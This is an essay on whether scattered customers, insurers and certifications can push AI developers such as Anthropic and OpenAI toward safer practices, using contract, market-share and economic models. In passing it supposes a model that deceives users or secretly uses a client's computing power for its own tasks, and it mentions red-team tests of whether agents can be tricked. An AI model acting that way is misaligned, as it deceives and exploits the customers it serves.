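# Whether Fragmented Customers Can Shape AI Developers' Safety Practices

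## Who buys AI models and what they can ask developers to change

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose models and sell access to them to consumers, businesses and public bodies. Some of these buyers ask developers for safety measures, such as deleting the buyer's data after use or testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Most of them are fragmented customers, meaning that each provides a small share of a developer's revenue and they make decisions separately. Whether such buyers can change what a developer does depends a good deal on how they buy, because the sales route determines who their contract is with and whether anyone will negotiate it.

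### How developers sell their models

Consumers mostly get access to AI models by opening an account with a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. They accept the standard terms and either pay monthly or use a limited version for free. OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). These subscribers don't negotiate their terms, but they can change whatever settings the developer offers, complain, or cancel.

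A business can instead connect its own software to the model. The software sends requests to the developer's servers and receives the model's output, and the developer charges by the amount of text sent and received. Anthropic earns most of its money from customers who pay by use. They brought in about $3.8 billion of its nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, while subscriptions brought in $789 million, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). OpenAI's sales to businesses overtook its sales to consumers only in the third quarter of 2026, its president Greg Brockman said at a conference, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*.

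Large buyers negotiate their contracts with AI developers. The best account of what they get is *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, by an economist at Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for US businesses and publishes data on their spending. Businesses that had signed or seen such contracts told him that the customer has the stronger position and that the developers' concessions are discounts. This evidence is secondhand, and he was answering a question about whether contracts lock customers in, so it doesn't show whether anyone also asked for safety terms. It does show that large customers have some bargaining power and use at least part of it to get lower prices.

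Cloud resale has grown fastest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft let business customers buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that this route brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic still sets the price and has a contract with the end customer, so a buyer who wants the model changed has to ask Anthropic. Amazon and Google could each put more pressure on Anthropic than an ordinary customer could, because they are its resellers, investors, suppliers of computing power and competitors. But they would use that influence for their own interests, and a hospital or law firm that buys through them has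 no particular claim on it.

Many companies never deal with a developer because they buy from an integrator, a company that builds a developer's model into a product it sells, as Microsoft does with its Copilot assistants. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 senior executives at large companies and found that 65% preferred to buy from an established supplier when it had a suitable product, citing trust, easier purchasing and a better fit with their existing systems. All three work for a16z, a venture capital firm that owns a stake in OpenAI, and the respondents were not a random sample. The preference still matters because an integrator's customer has no contract with the developer, so its demand reaches the developer only if the integrator chooses to pass it on or has to under a flow-down clause, a contract term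 that requires a supplier to impose the same requirement on its own suppliers.

Governments also buy AI models, usually under procurement rules and often on contract terms they have written themselves. They can be a minor source of income. Anthropic put its revenue from government agencies at less than 1% of its yearly total, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. That figure should not be generalized to the whole industry, because it covers only one developer, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over its contract in 2026. Unlike other customers, a government can also make rules for the company it buys from.

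### Few sellers and many buyers

Two developers receive most of the money that US businesses spend on models, and which one leads depends on which businesses are counted. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses in its data paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, whose share was rising fastest. The data cover over 70,000 US businesses, all of them Ramp clients, and many pay more than one developer. Wang and colleagues surveyed only large companies in January and found OpenAI well ahead of Anthropic: 78% of respondents used OpenAI's models in live products or operations, 44% used Anthropic's, and OpenAI received about 56% of respondents' spending on models.

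An analysis by OpenRouter, which Mint also covered, is hard to reconcile with the a16z survey. Among some 120,000 companies using both developers' tools, Anthropic had three-quarters of the combined spending at the start of the year and about half by September. Part of the difference must come from which companies were included, since the a16z survey left out the coding startups that buy Claude in bulk. a16z also has a stake in OpenAI, which is another reason not to rely on its ranking.

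A third way to rank developers is by revenue. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), but the two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic counts the full price of its sales through cloud providers and treats the providers' cut as a marketing cost. OpenAI says this inflates Anthropic's total by billions.

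The small number of leading developers matters more to a dissatisfied buyer than how they rank. A buyer who leaves one of them over a safety practice but still wants a model of the same quality has a handful of other companies to choose from.

AI developers sell to a great many buyers. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it served more than 2 million businesses, according to Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026). Anthropic's figures are more detailed because it published a prospectus in October before selling shares to the public. The table combines Financial Express' figures from that document with an estimate of the smaller accounts by Sacra, a firm that researches companies for investors. The last column was calculated by division, assuming yearly revenue of roughly $35 billion.

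| A customer's yearly spending with Anthropic | Number of customers | Share of revenue from one customer at the bottom of the band |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million or more | about 250 | 0.03% |
| $1 million or more | over 1,900 | 0.003% |
| $100,000 or more | over 11,900 | 0.0003% |
| Less than $100,000 | about 40 million | close to zero (the average is some $230 a year) |

Most firms would consider $1 million a year a large contract, but if a customer spending that much on Claude left, Anthropic would lose only 0.003% of its revenue.

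AI developers have many scattered customers, but their revenue is much more concentrated. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and in 2025 two unnamed customers accounted for 12% each. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. These are mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical services firms. Half of them spend more than $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm in the whole sample spends $16.32. If a few dozen of the heaviest users wanted the same safety measure, they would not need millions of other customers to join them in asking for it.

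### What a customer can ask for

Requests for safety differ in what the developer would have to do to grant them, and the differences decide much of what follows.

A product safeguard is a protection that customers receive with a product, such as data deletion, access controls or a log of who did what. For example, Anthropic's contract for schools keeps student data under the school's control wherever FERPA, the federal law on student records, applies. A developer can grant such a safeguard to one group of customers without changing anyone else's terms. Safeguards can also affect sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's struggles in the third quarter of 2026 partly to data retention on its Fable model, along with some unpopular models and a strong release from OpenAI. He doesn't say how many customers Anthropic lost over data retention.

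Usage restrictions, by contrast, bind the customer. They are the developer's rules against certain uses of its model. The same school contract allows schools to use Claude only in line with Anthropic's Usage Policy. A developer can also train the model to refuse a use, and that restriction holds even if the contract allows the use. Some customers may want fewer restrictions while others want more, and a buyer with a legitimate reason for a prohibited use will ask for an exception.

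A developer-wide practice is a safety measure that applies to a model or to the whole company, regardless of who buys the model. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. A developer cannot delay training for only one client. The cost of such a decision falls on all of the developer's sales, and the benefit goes largely to people who are not its customers.

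A customer can win a product safeguard without changing the practices that affect all of a developer's customers. For example, a bank that secures strict deletion of its data protects itself, but the model it uses went through the same tests as everyone else's. Evidence that developers respond to customers on data protection is therefore weak evidence that they would respond on testing or release timing.

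### Leaving and complaining

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, distinguishes two ways people respond when an organization they deal with gets worse. Exit means leaving, as when a customer cancels or switches to a competitor. Voice means complaining or negotiating while staying. Exit costs the seller money but gives it little information, since a canceled account looks much the same whether the customer disliked the price, the quality or the safety record. With voice, the seller learns the reason, but it can ignore the complaint if it doesn't believe the customer would leave.

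Large customers' threats to leave an AI developer seem believable. According to Reuters, Anthropic disclosed as a risk that many of its biggest customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at will. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) found that heavy users tend to keep several suppliers, and 81% of the large companies that Wang and colleagues surveyed were using or testing three or more model families. JPMorgan Chase has partnerships with both OpenAI and Anthropic for their cybersecurity models. A buyer with several suppliers can shift some of its spending from one to another without dropping any of them.

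Other buyers cannot easily switch suppliers. The automation company Zapier polled 500 US executives, and 47% said their enterprise would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). However, a sudden cutoff is harsher than a planned move over several months, and Zapier has a commercial interest in the topic because it sells software that links many suppliers' products. Wang and colleagues also think that switching costs are rising. But OpenRouter found that a quarter of the two leaders' combined business moved from one to the other within about nine months, so customers clearly can switch. Brockman attributes OpenAI's recovery to new coding tools, and Bloomberg also cites aggressive price cuts, but neither account mentions safety.

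### When a change counts as the customers' doing

A developer may adopt a measure that its customers wanted, but for other reasons. To credit customers with a change, one needs to know that their demand came first and that the developer then changed its practice, not just the way it described an old one. One also needs to rule out better explanations, chiefly the law, pressure from the developer's own staff, and plans the developer already had.

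The school contract shows how easily the law's influence can be mistaken for customer pressure. Schools surely want control over their students' data, and the contract gives it to them, but FERPA would push a supplier toward such a term even if no school had asked for it. A larger case came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department put export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers to comply. If a client had asked in May for tighter limits on who could use those models, the shutdown would have looked like a response to that request, even though the export restrictions caused it.

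A developer's own plans are harder to rule out as the reason for a safety change, especially at a company that presents itself as committed to safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of AI. When such a company tightens its testing, a reasonable first guess is that it planned to do so anyway. The company's statement that customers asked for the change is only weak evidence that they caused it, because companies have commercial reasons to say they listen to customers.

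Comparisons give better evidence of customer influence. If two developers work under the same laws, but only one faces a demand from its customers and only that one changes its practices, this suggests that the customers influenced it. It is also evidence of customer influence when a developer makes a change it had publicly resisted, or makes a change only for the clients who asked. Such clear comparisons are rare because most contracts are confidential. Customer influence can also go undetected, since a developer that expects a complaint may act before anyone makes it.

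## The case that customer demands change developers' practices

The main argument that customers can change developers' practices depends on developers anticipating customers' concerns. If buyers hold back because they can't judge how risky a model is, a developer can sell more by making the model safer or proving that it is safe enough, whether or not anyone complains. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) sets out a full version of this argument.

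They treat uncertainty about AI risk as a market failure, because buyers who can't measure a risk don't know how much to pay to avoid it. They expect insurance, auditing, purchasing standards and investors' checks to help correct this. A developer that reduced its risks would win more contracts and raise money on better terms, and its competitors would copy it. The authors want these pressures to work alongside regulation and don't claim that markets alone can protect the public.

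### Why a cautious buyer may pay for safety

Tomei and colleagues express a buyer's decision in a formula:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

RAV, the risk-adjusted value, is what a purchase is worth to the buyer after a deduction for risk. E(X) is the probability-weighted average return the buyer expects. σ(X), the standard deviation, measures how widely returns spread around that average. λ is the buyer's aversion to risk, and a buyer with a λ of zero cares only about the average.

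Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI products that draft letters to patients. Product A would save more money on average but sometimes makes expensive mistakes. Product B's results vary less, and its seller has tested it more thoroughly.

| | Expected yearly return, E(X) | Spread, σ(X) | Value to a bold buyer (λ = 0.1) | Value to a cautious buyer (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $940,000 | $700,000 |
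| Product B | $900,000 | $200,000 | $880,000 | $800,000 |

A bold hospital buys product A. A cautious one buys product B, although it expects to earn $100,000 less, and the choice flips at a λ of 0.25. To win the cautious hospital back, the seller of product A can cut its price by more than $100,000 a year or bring the spread below $400,000 through better testing. For a single customer, the discount is probably cheaper. But the seller has to give the discount to every cautious customer, while it pays for most of the testing only once. With 100 such customers, the discounts would cost over $10 million a year, so a $5 million testing program would be cheaper. On this reasoning, many small customers make safety work more attractive to a developer.

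In the formula, E(X) is the buyer's own return, and Tomei and colleagues note that it leaves out effects on other people unless someone deliberately adds them. If the model behind product A also helped a stranger commit fraud, the hospital's figures would stay the same unless the victims could sue the hospital or the news damaged its reputation. The hospital therefore rewards a developer for fewer errors in letters, but not for checking whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

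Some evidence suggests that uncertainty deters buyers. TechInformed cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which nearly two-thirds of respondents named security and risk concerns as the main barrier. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, found that more than 90% of the businesses it surveyed thought they needed insurance against AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it. But saying so in a survey did not commit them to paying. In an earlier McKinsey survey, 88% of respondents said they used AI regularly in at least one part of the business, though most organizations were still at the pilot stage. Worry about risk seems to slow large purchases more than it prevents small ones.

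Ignorance can also make buyers less cautious. Tomei and colleagues allow for this in a second formula, λ(I) = λ₀ · e^(sI), where I is the gap between what the seller and the buyer know, λ₀ is the buyer's aversion to risk when there is no gap, and s describes how the buyer reacts to the gap. If s is positive, poorly informed buyers become more cautious and a developer gains by disclosing more, but if s is negative, they become less cautious and a developer could lose sales by telling them more. For example, with s at −0.5 and I at 1, a hospital whose λ would be 0.4 if fully informed acts as though it were 0.24, and it buys product A. Tomei and colleagues think that buyers underestimate risk during periods of AI hype, but they don't estimate s, so the formula doesn't show which reaction is more common.

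Anthropic has bet that safety will attract customers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an audience of business and government customers that making models safe and reliable doesn't conflict with having the best model, according to CIO Dive. An Anthropic information sheet presents its research on hidden triggers in models as relevant to companies worried about data breaches and sabotage. By December 2025, Fortune was describing Claude as the model that businesses seemed to like best. That popularity is consistent with customers valuing safety, but a simpler explanation is that they liked Claude's coding tools. Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted the company finds it hard to balance safety with commercial pressure.

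### How a demand reaches the developer

Large customers can write their demands into the contract. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) advises them to seek, in addition to promises about training data and copyright, the right to test the system with simulated attacks before using it, notice of safety incidents and major model changes, audits of security and data handling, and the right to leave after a safety failure. The developer would have to keep records, explain how its system works and cooperate with audits, and the customer would do the checking.

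According to the article, suppliers will probably refuse some of these demands, such as paying for harm caused by biased or inaccurate outputs. The article suggests that customers then ask for bias checks or human review instead. This would replace a demand for money with a demand for a safety practice, which is the kind of change the optimistic case needs. However, the article is advice to customers and doesn't show how often suppliers agree. Even when they do, the effect may not extend beyond the two companies, because the customer's test results usually stay between them.

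Security questionnaires are open to more buyers. A customer's security or purchasing team sends the supplier a list of questions before signing, and the supplier's staff answer them, often with no outside check. Whoever fills in the form may not know the answers. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) discusses this problem with David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders in insurance disputes. The questions there come from insurers, but Halbreich says that clients' requirements raise the same difficulty. He advises risk managers to collect information from each product team months ahead. He also points out that they can more easily confirm that their company has a policy than that its staff follow it. A customer who is told only about policies learns little about what the company does in practice.

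The National Law Review article recommends that an integrator's customers require the right to approve the companies it relies on, along with a flow-down clause, which obliges the integrator to get the developer's agreement and check that it complies. This can strengthen a demand, because an integrator buying for thousands of customers is a much larger client than any one of them. But the article warns that the developer's terms may conflict with what the customer wants. The integrator may then add its own filter or accept the legal risk, without the developer ever hearing of the demand.

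Developers can learn what customers demand from lost sales, without any formal request. A customer turns down a product, the salesperson notes why, and a product manager who sees the same reason many times asks for a change. Nobody outside the company checks these notes, and a salesperson may write "price" when the customer was worried about safety. There is very little public evidence for this process. The closest is Zvi Mowshowitz's remark that data retention contributed to Anthropic's weak third quarter, which concerned a product safeguard.

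### One certificate for many customers

All these channels are stronger when customers ask for the same thing. Anthropic can afford to refuse an unusual request from one customer that spends $1 million a year. But 1,000 such customers spend $1 billion, or about 3% of the company's revenue. If each of them requires the same certificate, one audit satisfies them all, and failing to get it puts all the contracts at risk. The customers don't have to know about each other, because they can copy the requirement from a published standard. A shared form works similarly. For example, a coalition of US public agencies uses the GovAI FactSheet to ask AI suppliers the same questions.

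Small customers benefit too, because they can look up a certificate they could never have negotiated. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes security standards, runs a public registry for this purpose. Its *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows Anthropic's certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its AI systems.

To get an ISO 42001 certificate, a developer has to assign responsibilities, assess risks, and set up procedures for testing and monitoring its systems. An outside certification body checks that it has done so. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January of that year and called itself one of the first leading AI developers to have one. The audit firm Schellman, supervised by a national accreditation board, issued it. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* also lists ISO 42001 as covering the company's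 consumer and business products and its models.

SOC 2 is an older kind of audit that examines a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality, under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. OpenAI has a Type 2 report, which covers how the controls worked over a period of time. The report it offered customers in 2025 covered January to June of that year.

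A buyer can easily misread what a certificate covers. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists three audit programs that cover ChatGPT Enterprise, but only two of them cover ChatGPT Business or OpenAI Presence, a platform for running customer service and other agents. Salesforce has an ISO 42001 certificate for Agentforce, its product for building AI agents. The certificate covers how Salesforce manages its AI, but not how another company trained any model that Salesforce bought from it.

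In announcing its certificate, Anthropic attributed it to a commitment to safety and presented reassurance for its partners and the public as a further benefit. OpenAI's SOC 2 report is better evidence of whether customers prompted these audits. It covers the business versions of ChatGPT and the service through which companies connect their own software, but not the consumer version, although consumers also have private data in ChatGPT. If the company's own values were the main reason for the audit, one would expect it to include the consumer version. The most likely explanation is that business customers ask for SOC 2 reports and consumers don't.

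The standard that combines scattered customers' demands also limits what those demands can achieve. Now that OpenAI and Anthropic both have ISO 42001 certificates, a customer that requires one gives neither company a reason to do more. Pushing them further would take a stricter standard, or customers who ask what the developer's procedures found.

### Procedures and behavior

Critics of certification can object that an audit of management procedures doesn't show how a model behaves, and they are right about ISO 42001. A developer could follow every procedure in its ISO 42001 system and still release a model that deceives users, as long as it assessed the risk and recorded its decision. Supporters can reply that procedures still matter, because a developer that must test its models and record the results will have records that customers, insurers and courts can ask for. But the certificate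 then only helps customers get evidence about the model, and they still have to ask for the test results.

AIUC-1 is an attempt to close this gap. The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025 as a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as answering a customer's call or changing a database. Business buyers ask for the certificate, and sellers must meet more than 50 requirements to get it. Outside auditors examine the seller's documents, while AIUC itself tests whether the agent can be tricked or takes actions it shouldn't. LRQA, an audit firm, says certified agents go through thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. It names UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs as early adopters. All three sell automation or agents, and none is a leading developer of general-purpose models. AIUC-1 therefore shows that a certificate can include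 tests of behavior, but it doesn't yet show that customers can get such tests from OpenAI or Anthropic.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser finds several weaknesses in the standard. It doesn't define an AI agent, so the seller chooses which system to certify. The seller also chooses its auditor, and auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient. Documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and effects on society.

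Zeltser's most serious concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this with the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on claims if they certified unsafe agents. The rating agencies differed in this respect, but the strength of AIUC's incentive depends on how much insurance it sells and how much of the risk it keeps. AIUC also has ties to Anthropic, a developer that customers might one day want it to certify. One of its founders used to work there, and Fortune (2025) lists Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann among its investors.

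Even so, scattered buyers can now find the result easily. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in June that companies on its registry could add an AIUC-1 mark to their listing. The link to insurance has also produced at least one policy. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs was the first company to get AIUC-1-backed cover for its voice agents, under a certification that involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

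### What insurers ask for and what they refuse to cover

Insurers have a longer record of changing safety practices. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, gives the example of fire safety. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and most state and local governments have written such private model codes into law. The paper argues that owners comply mainly because they couldn't insure their buildings otherwise. Tomei and colleagues describe a more recent case in which owners of commercial buildings replaced their roofs to lower their premiums. Building owners are scattered customers of the insurer, but they all faced the same conditions.

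An insurer could set conditions directly for an AI developer that it covers. Underwriters of AI policies often run simulations to see how likely a system is to make errors, which amounts to an audit, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (2026). But CSIS puts the upper limits for specialist AI cover at only $25 million to $50 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025), although one person familiar with the matter said the real figure was much lower. OpenAI also considered insuring itself with investors' money.

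The head of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, told The Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone offered it. For now, an insurer that threatens to withdraw $50 million of cover has little influence over such a company. But even a small policy can help a developer reassure investors and regulators that an outsider has examined its risks, which may matter more to Anthropic and OpenAI as they prepare to go public.

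Insurers can also influence developers through the businesses that use their models. Underwriters now ask these businesses for evaluation results, records of bias tests, plans for human review and model cards, which are developers' summaries of what a model can do and how it performed in tests. A business that didn't train the model has to get much of this from the developer. The insurer Beazley asks questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. A false answer can give the insurer grounds to reject a claim, so these questions carry more weight than an ordinary customer's questionnaire. Halbreich therefore advises policyholders to negotiate wording under which only deliberate and important misstatements count against them.

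So far, though, insurers have done more to avoid AI risks than to set conditions for covering them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. Under the broadest, a business's general liability policy doesn't cover bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley went further with an exclusion for management and professional liability policies. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", as quoted in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

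According to CSIS, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI by April 2026, and more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions during the year. Insurers don't necessarily use the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG and Chubb can apply the standard exclusions, but AIG says it adopts all such forms automatically. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that even one of the people who wrote the standard exclusions didn't know in July how many insurers were adopting them. Counting exclusions may also miss some lost coverage, since the law firm Fenwick warns in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* that insurers can narrow a policy through its definitions without adding an AI exclusion.

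An insurance exclusion should make a business more careful about which model it buys, because the business would bear the losses itself. In the hospital example, the difference in spread between products A and B would matter more. But an exclusion for all AI applies whether or not the developer is careful. It doesn't help the hospital find out which product is safer, and the hospital can't get its cover back by choosing the safer one.

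Insurers are also under some pressure to keep covering AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in October 2026 that it would advise clients to use other insurers if they imposed AI exclusions. This shows how scattered customers can gain bargaining power through an intermediary, but they are asking for insurance, which they could get without any developer changing its models.

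Insurance that depends on tests would give developers a clearer reason to change their practices. Munich Re, for example, insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool after evaluating it. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Fenwick describes such cover as still early-stage and not widely adopted.

According to CSIS, the main obstacle is that insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the safeguards clients describe exist. Cyber insurance had the same problem. Underwriters' questionnaires became a standard checklist for company security in the 2010s, but in the roughly 20 years the market took to mature, insurers never built a reliable way to check the answers.

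## The case that scattered demands are too weak

Customers may want safer models and still fail to get them. They face four separate problems, and solving one may not solve the others. For example, a good safety certificate would help buyers recognize a safe model, but it wouldn't make them care about harm to strangers.

### Free riding among customers

A customer that persuades a developer to test its models more thoroughly before release has to pay for the lawyers and the months of negotiation. Every other customer then gets the same safer model without sharing that expense, so each of them does better by letting someone else bargain. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, made this argument about groups in general. He concluded that self-interested members of a large group, even if they all agree on the goal, won't act for their common benefit unless someone forces them or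 rewards them separately for taking part.

Olson argues that size hurts a group in several ways. Each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, a few members are less likely to gain enough to cover the cost themselves, and agreement is harder to reach. The most important factor is whether anyone would notice if one member did nothing. If a single member gains enough to pay the whole cost alone, the group will probably get what it wants. In a somewhat larger group, where members still notice when someone stops contributing, Olson thought the result could go either way. In a very large group, nobody notices and the group does not act.

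Anthropic's 40 million or so small accounts are clearly a very large group in this sense, but its five biggest customers, which bring in about a quarter of its revenue, may not be. Olson expected a group whose members had very unequal stakes to do better than its size would suggest, with the biggest members paying more than their share. The best reply to the free-rider argument is therefore that a few heavy users might pay for better testing that benefits everyone.

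Customers can also pay for safety without organizing. *Olson's Logic of Collective Action*, a review essay written 50 years after the book, discusses firms that sell an ordinary product and use the profits to provide a public good. A company that buys Claude because it writes good code helps fund Anthropic's safety research this way. But the developer decides how much to spend on safety, and a competitor that spends less can charge less.

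Free riding is a much bigger problem for developer-wide practices than for product safeguards. A bank that negotiates strict deletion of its own data, for example, keeps most of the benefit.

### Harm to people who are not customers

Even if customers overcame free riding and bargained as one, they would still ask for too little safety, because much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on other people. *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024) makes this point about developers, which profit from more capable models but bear only a fraction of the harm when safety fails. Its examples include large disinformation campaigns and easier access to details about biochemical weapons.

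The same reasoning applies to customers. A safety measure might cost $50 million and prevent expected losses of $20 million to customers and $300 million to everyone else. Society would see a net gain of $270 million, but even perfectly organized customers would offer no more than $20 million for the measure.

The best reply is that the two kinds of harm often have the same cause. A model that secretly used a client's computing power for its own tasks would alarm safety researchers, and it would also annoy the client, who pays for that computing power. A developer that prevents this protects both the client and the public. I expect the overlap to be large for unreliable or disobedient behavior and small for rare, global disasters. A company that picks the more careful of two developers lowers the risk of such a disaster very slightly, and everyone else shares the benefit.

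Safety research raises a further difficulty. If a developer publishes a method that makes models safer, its competitors can use it too, and a customer that wants the benefit can buy from any developer that uses it.

Law can narrow the gap by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Rehse and colleagues compare product liability to a tax on unsafe systems and propose that the EU pay developers fixed rewards for reaching safety milestones. Both remedies depend on governments, because no customer has a reason to pay for them.

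### Safety that buyers cannot see

Customers also have to be able to tell which model is safer. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to explain what happens when buyers can't judge quality. In his example, the quality of cars is evenly distributed between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times as much, so every car should sell. But only the owner knows a particular car's quality.

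At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of the better cars stop selling, and the average car left is worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so nobody trades.

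The market for AI models hasn't collapsed. Customers know the price and can judge much of a model's performance by using it, but the quality they can't observe suffers. If buyers can't distinguish a carefully tested model from a carelessly tested one, they will pay the same for both, and the developer that spent less on testing keeps the savings.

Akerlof's answer was that people who can identify and guarantee quality stand to profit from doing so. Reputation should also help, since the leading AI developers are few and well known, unlike the anonymous sellers in his example. But reputation depends on customers eventually discovering the quality of what they bought. The owner of a bad car learns that it is bad fairly soon, whereas a law firm could use a model for years without discovering that it would help someone make a weapon. Certificates can give buyers this information only if they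 trust the certifier. Akerlof also warned that such institutions tend to concentrate power, which is similar to Zeltser's complaint about AIUC.

His argument assumes that the seller knows the quality of the product. In his model, trade goes ahead if both sides have the same estimate of it. Developers don't fully know how dangerous their own models are, and where they know no more than their customers, disclosure won't help much until someone invents a better test.

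### Terms that nobody negotiates

Most customers have no chance to negotiate their terms. Anthropic's smaller accounts spend about $230 a year on average, and an hour of a lawyer's time could easily cost more. Neither side would gain from negotiating, so the customer accepts the standard terms or goes without the product. If other developers' terms are no better, switching doesn't help either.

An improvement to a developer's standard terms reaches every small customer at once. If the developer can't tell which customers read the terms, it has to satisfy those who do, so a careful minority may protect everyone else. But customers with lawyers often negotiate their own contracts, and a developer can meet their demands there without changing the standard terms. OpenAI's SOC 2 report, which leaves out the consumer version of ChatGPT, fits this pattern.

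### How many customers would have to leave

A developer has no financial reason to meet a customer demand if refusing would cost it less. Suppose a developer has 10,000 customers, each of which brings in $20,000 of profit a year, and some of them want a safety measure that would cost $50 million a year. At least 2,500 customers ($50 million divided by $20,000) would have to credibly threaten to leave before the developer had a financial reason to agree.

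A customer's threat to leave is credible only if leaving is worth the trouble. Suppose that another developer already has the safety measure, and that the amounts customers who care about it think it is worth are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000 a year. Each of these customers will leave if the measure is worth more to them than the cost of switching.

| Yearly cost of switching | Share of interested customers who would leave | Interested customers needed |
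|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | 2,500 |
| $1,000 | 90% | 2,778 |
| $5,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| $8,000 | 20% | 12,500, more than the developer has |

Once switching costs more than $7,500, the developer can refuse even if every customer wants the measure. It can also refuse if no competitor offers the measure, because a customer would then gain nothing by leaving.

The customers could try a pledge that takes effect only when 2,500 of them have signed. Olson considered a similar scheme and thought it would fail. Each customer knows it will benefit if enough others sign, so it has a reason to sign only if its signature is likely to be decisive.

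Even 2,500 believable threats may not be enough, because the developer can offer money instead. If switching costs $5,000, a discount of $5,000 will keep every one of these customers. Giving it to all 2,500 costs $12.5 million, a quarter of the price of the measure. But if the developer can't tell who is bluffing and has to offer the discount to all 10,000 customers, it will spend $50 million, the full price of the measure, and might as well adopt it. The customers who described their contracts to Ramp's economist had received discounts, which suggests that developers can often target discounts.

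One large customer changes the result a great deal. Keep the total profit at $200 million, but let one customer bring in $40 million and the others about $16,000 each. If the large customer threatens to leave, only 625 small ones have to join it. Without it, 3,125 small customers would have to make the threat. A customer that brought in $50 million would not need any others to join it. The example is not far from reality, since two customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If two customers in the example each brought in 12% of the profit, only 132 small ones would have to join them.

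A large customer can also block a measure. Suppose the measure would delay a new model, and the $40 million customer would leave over the delay. Adopting it would then cost the developer $90 million, and 5,625 small customers would have to threaten to leave to match that cost.

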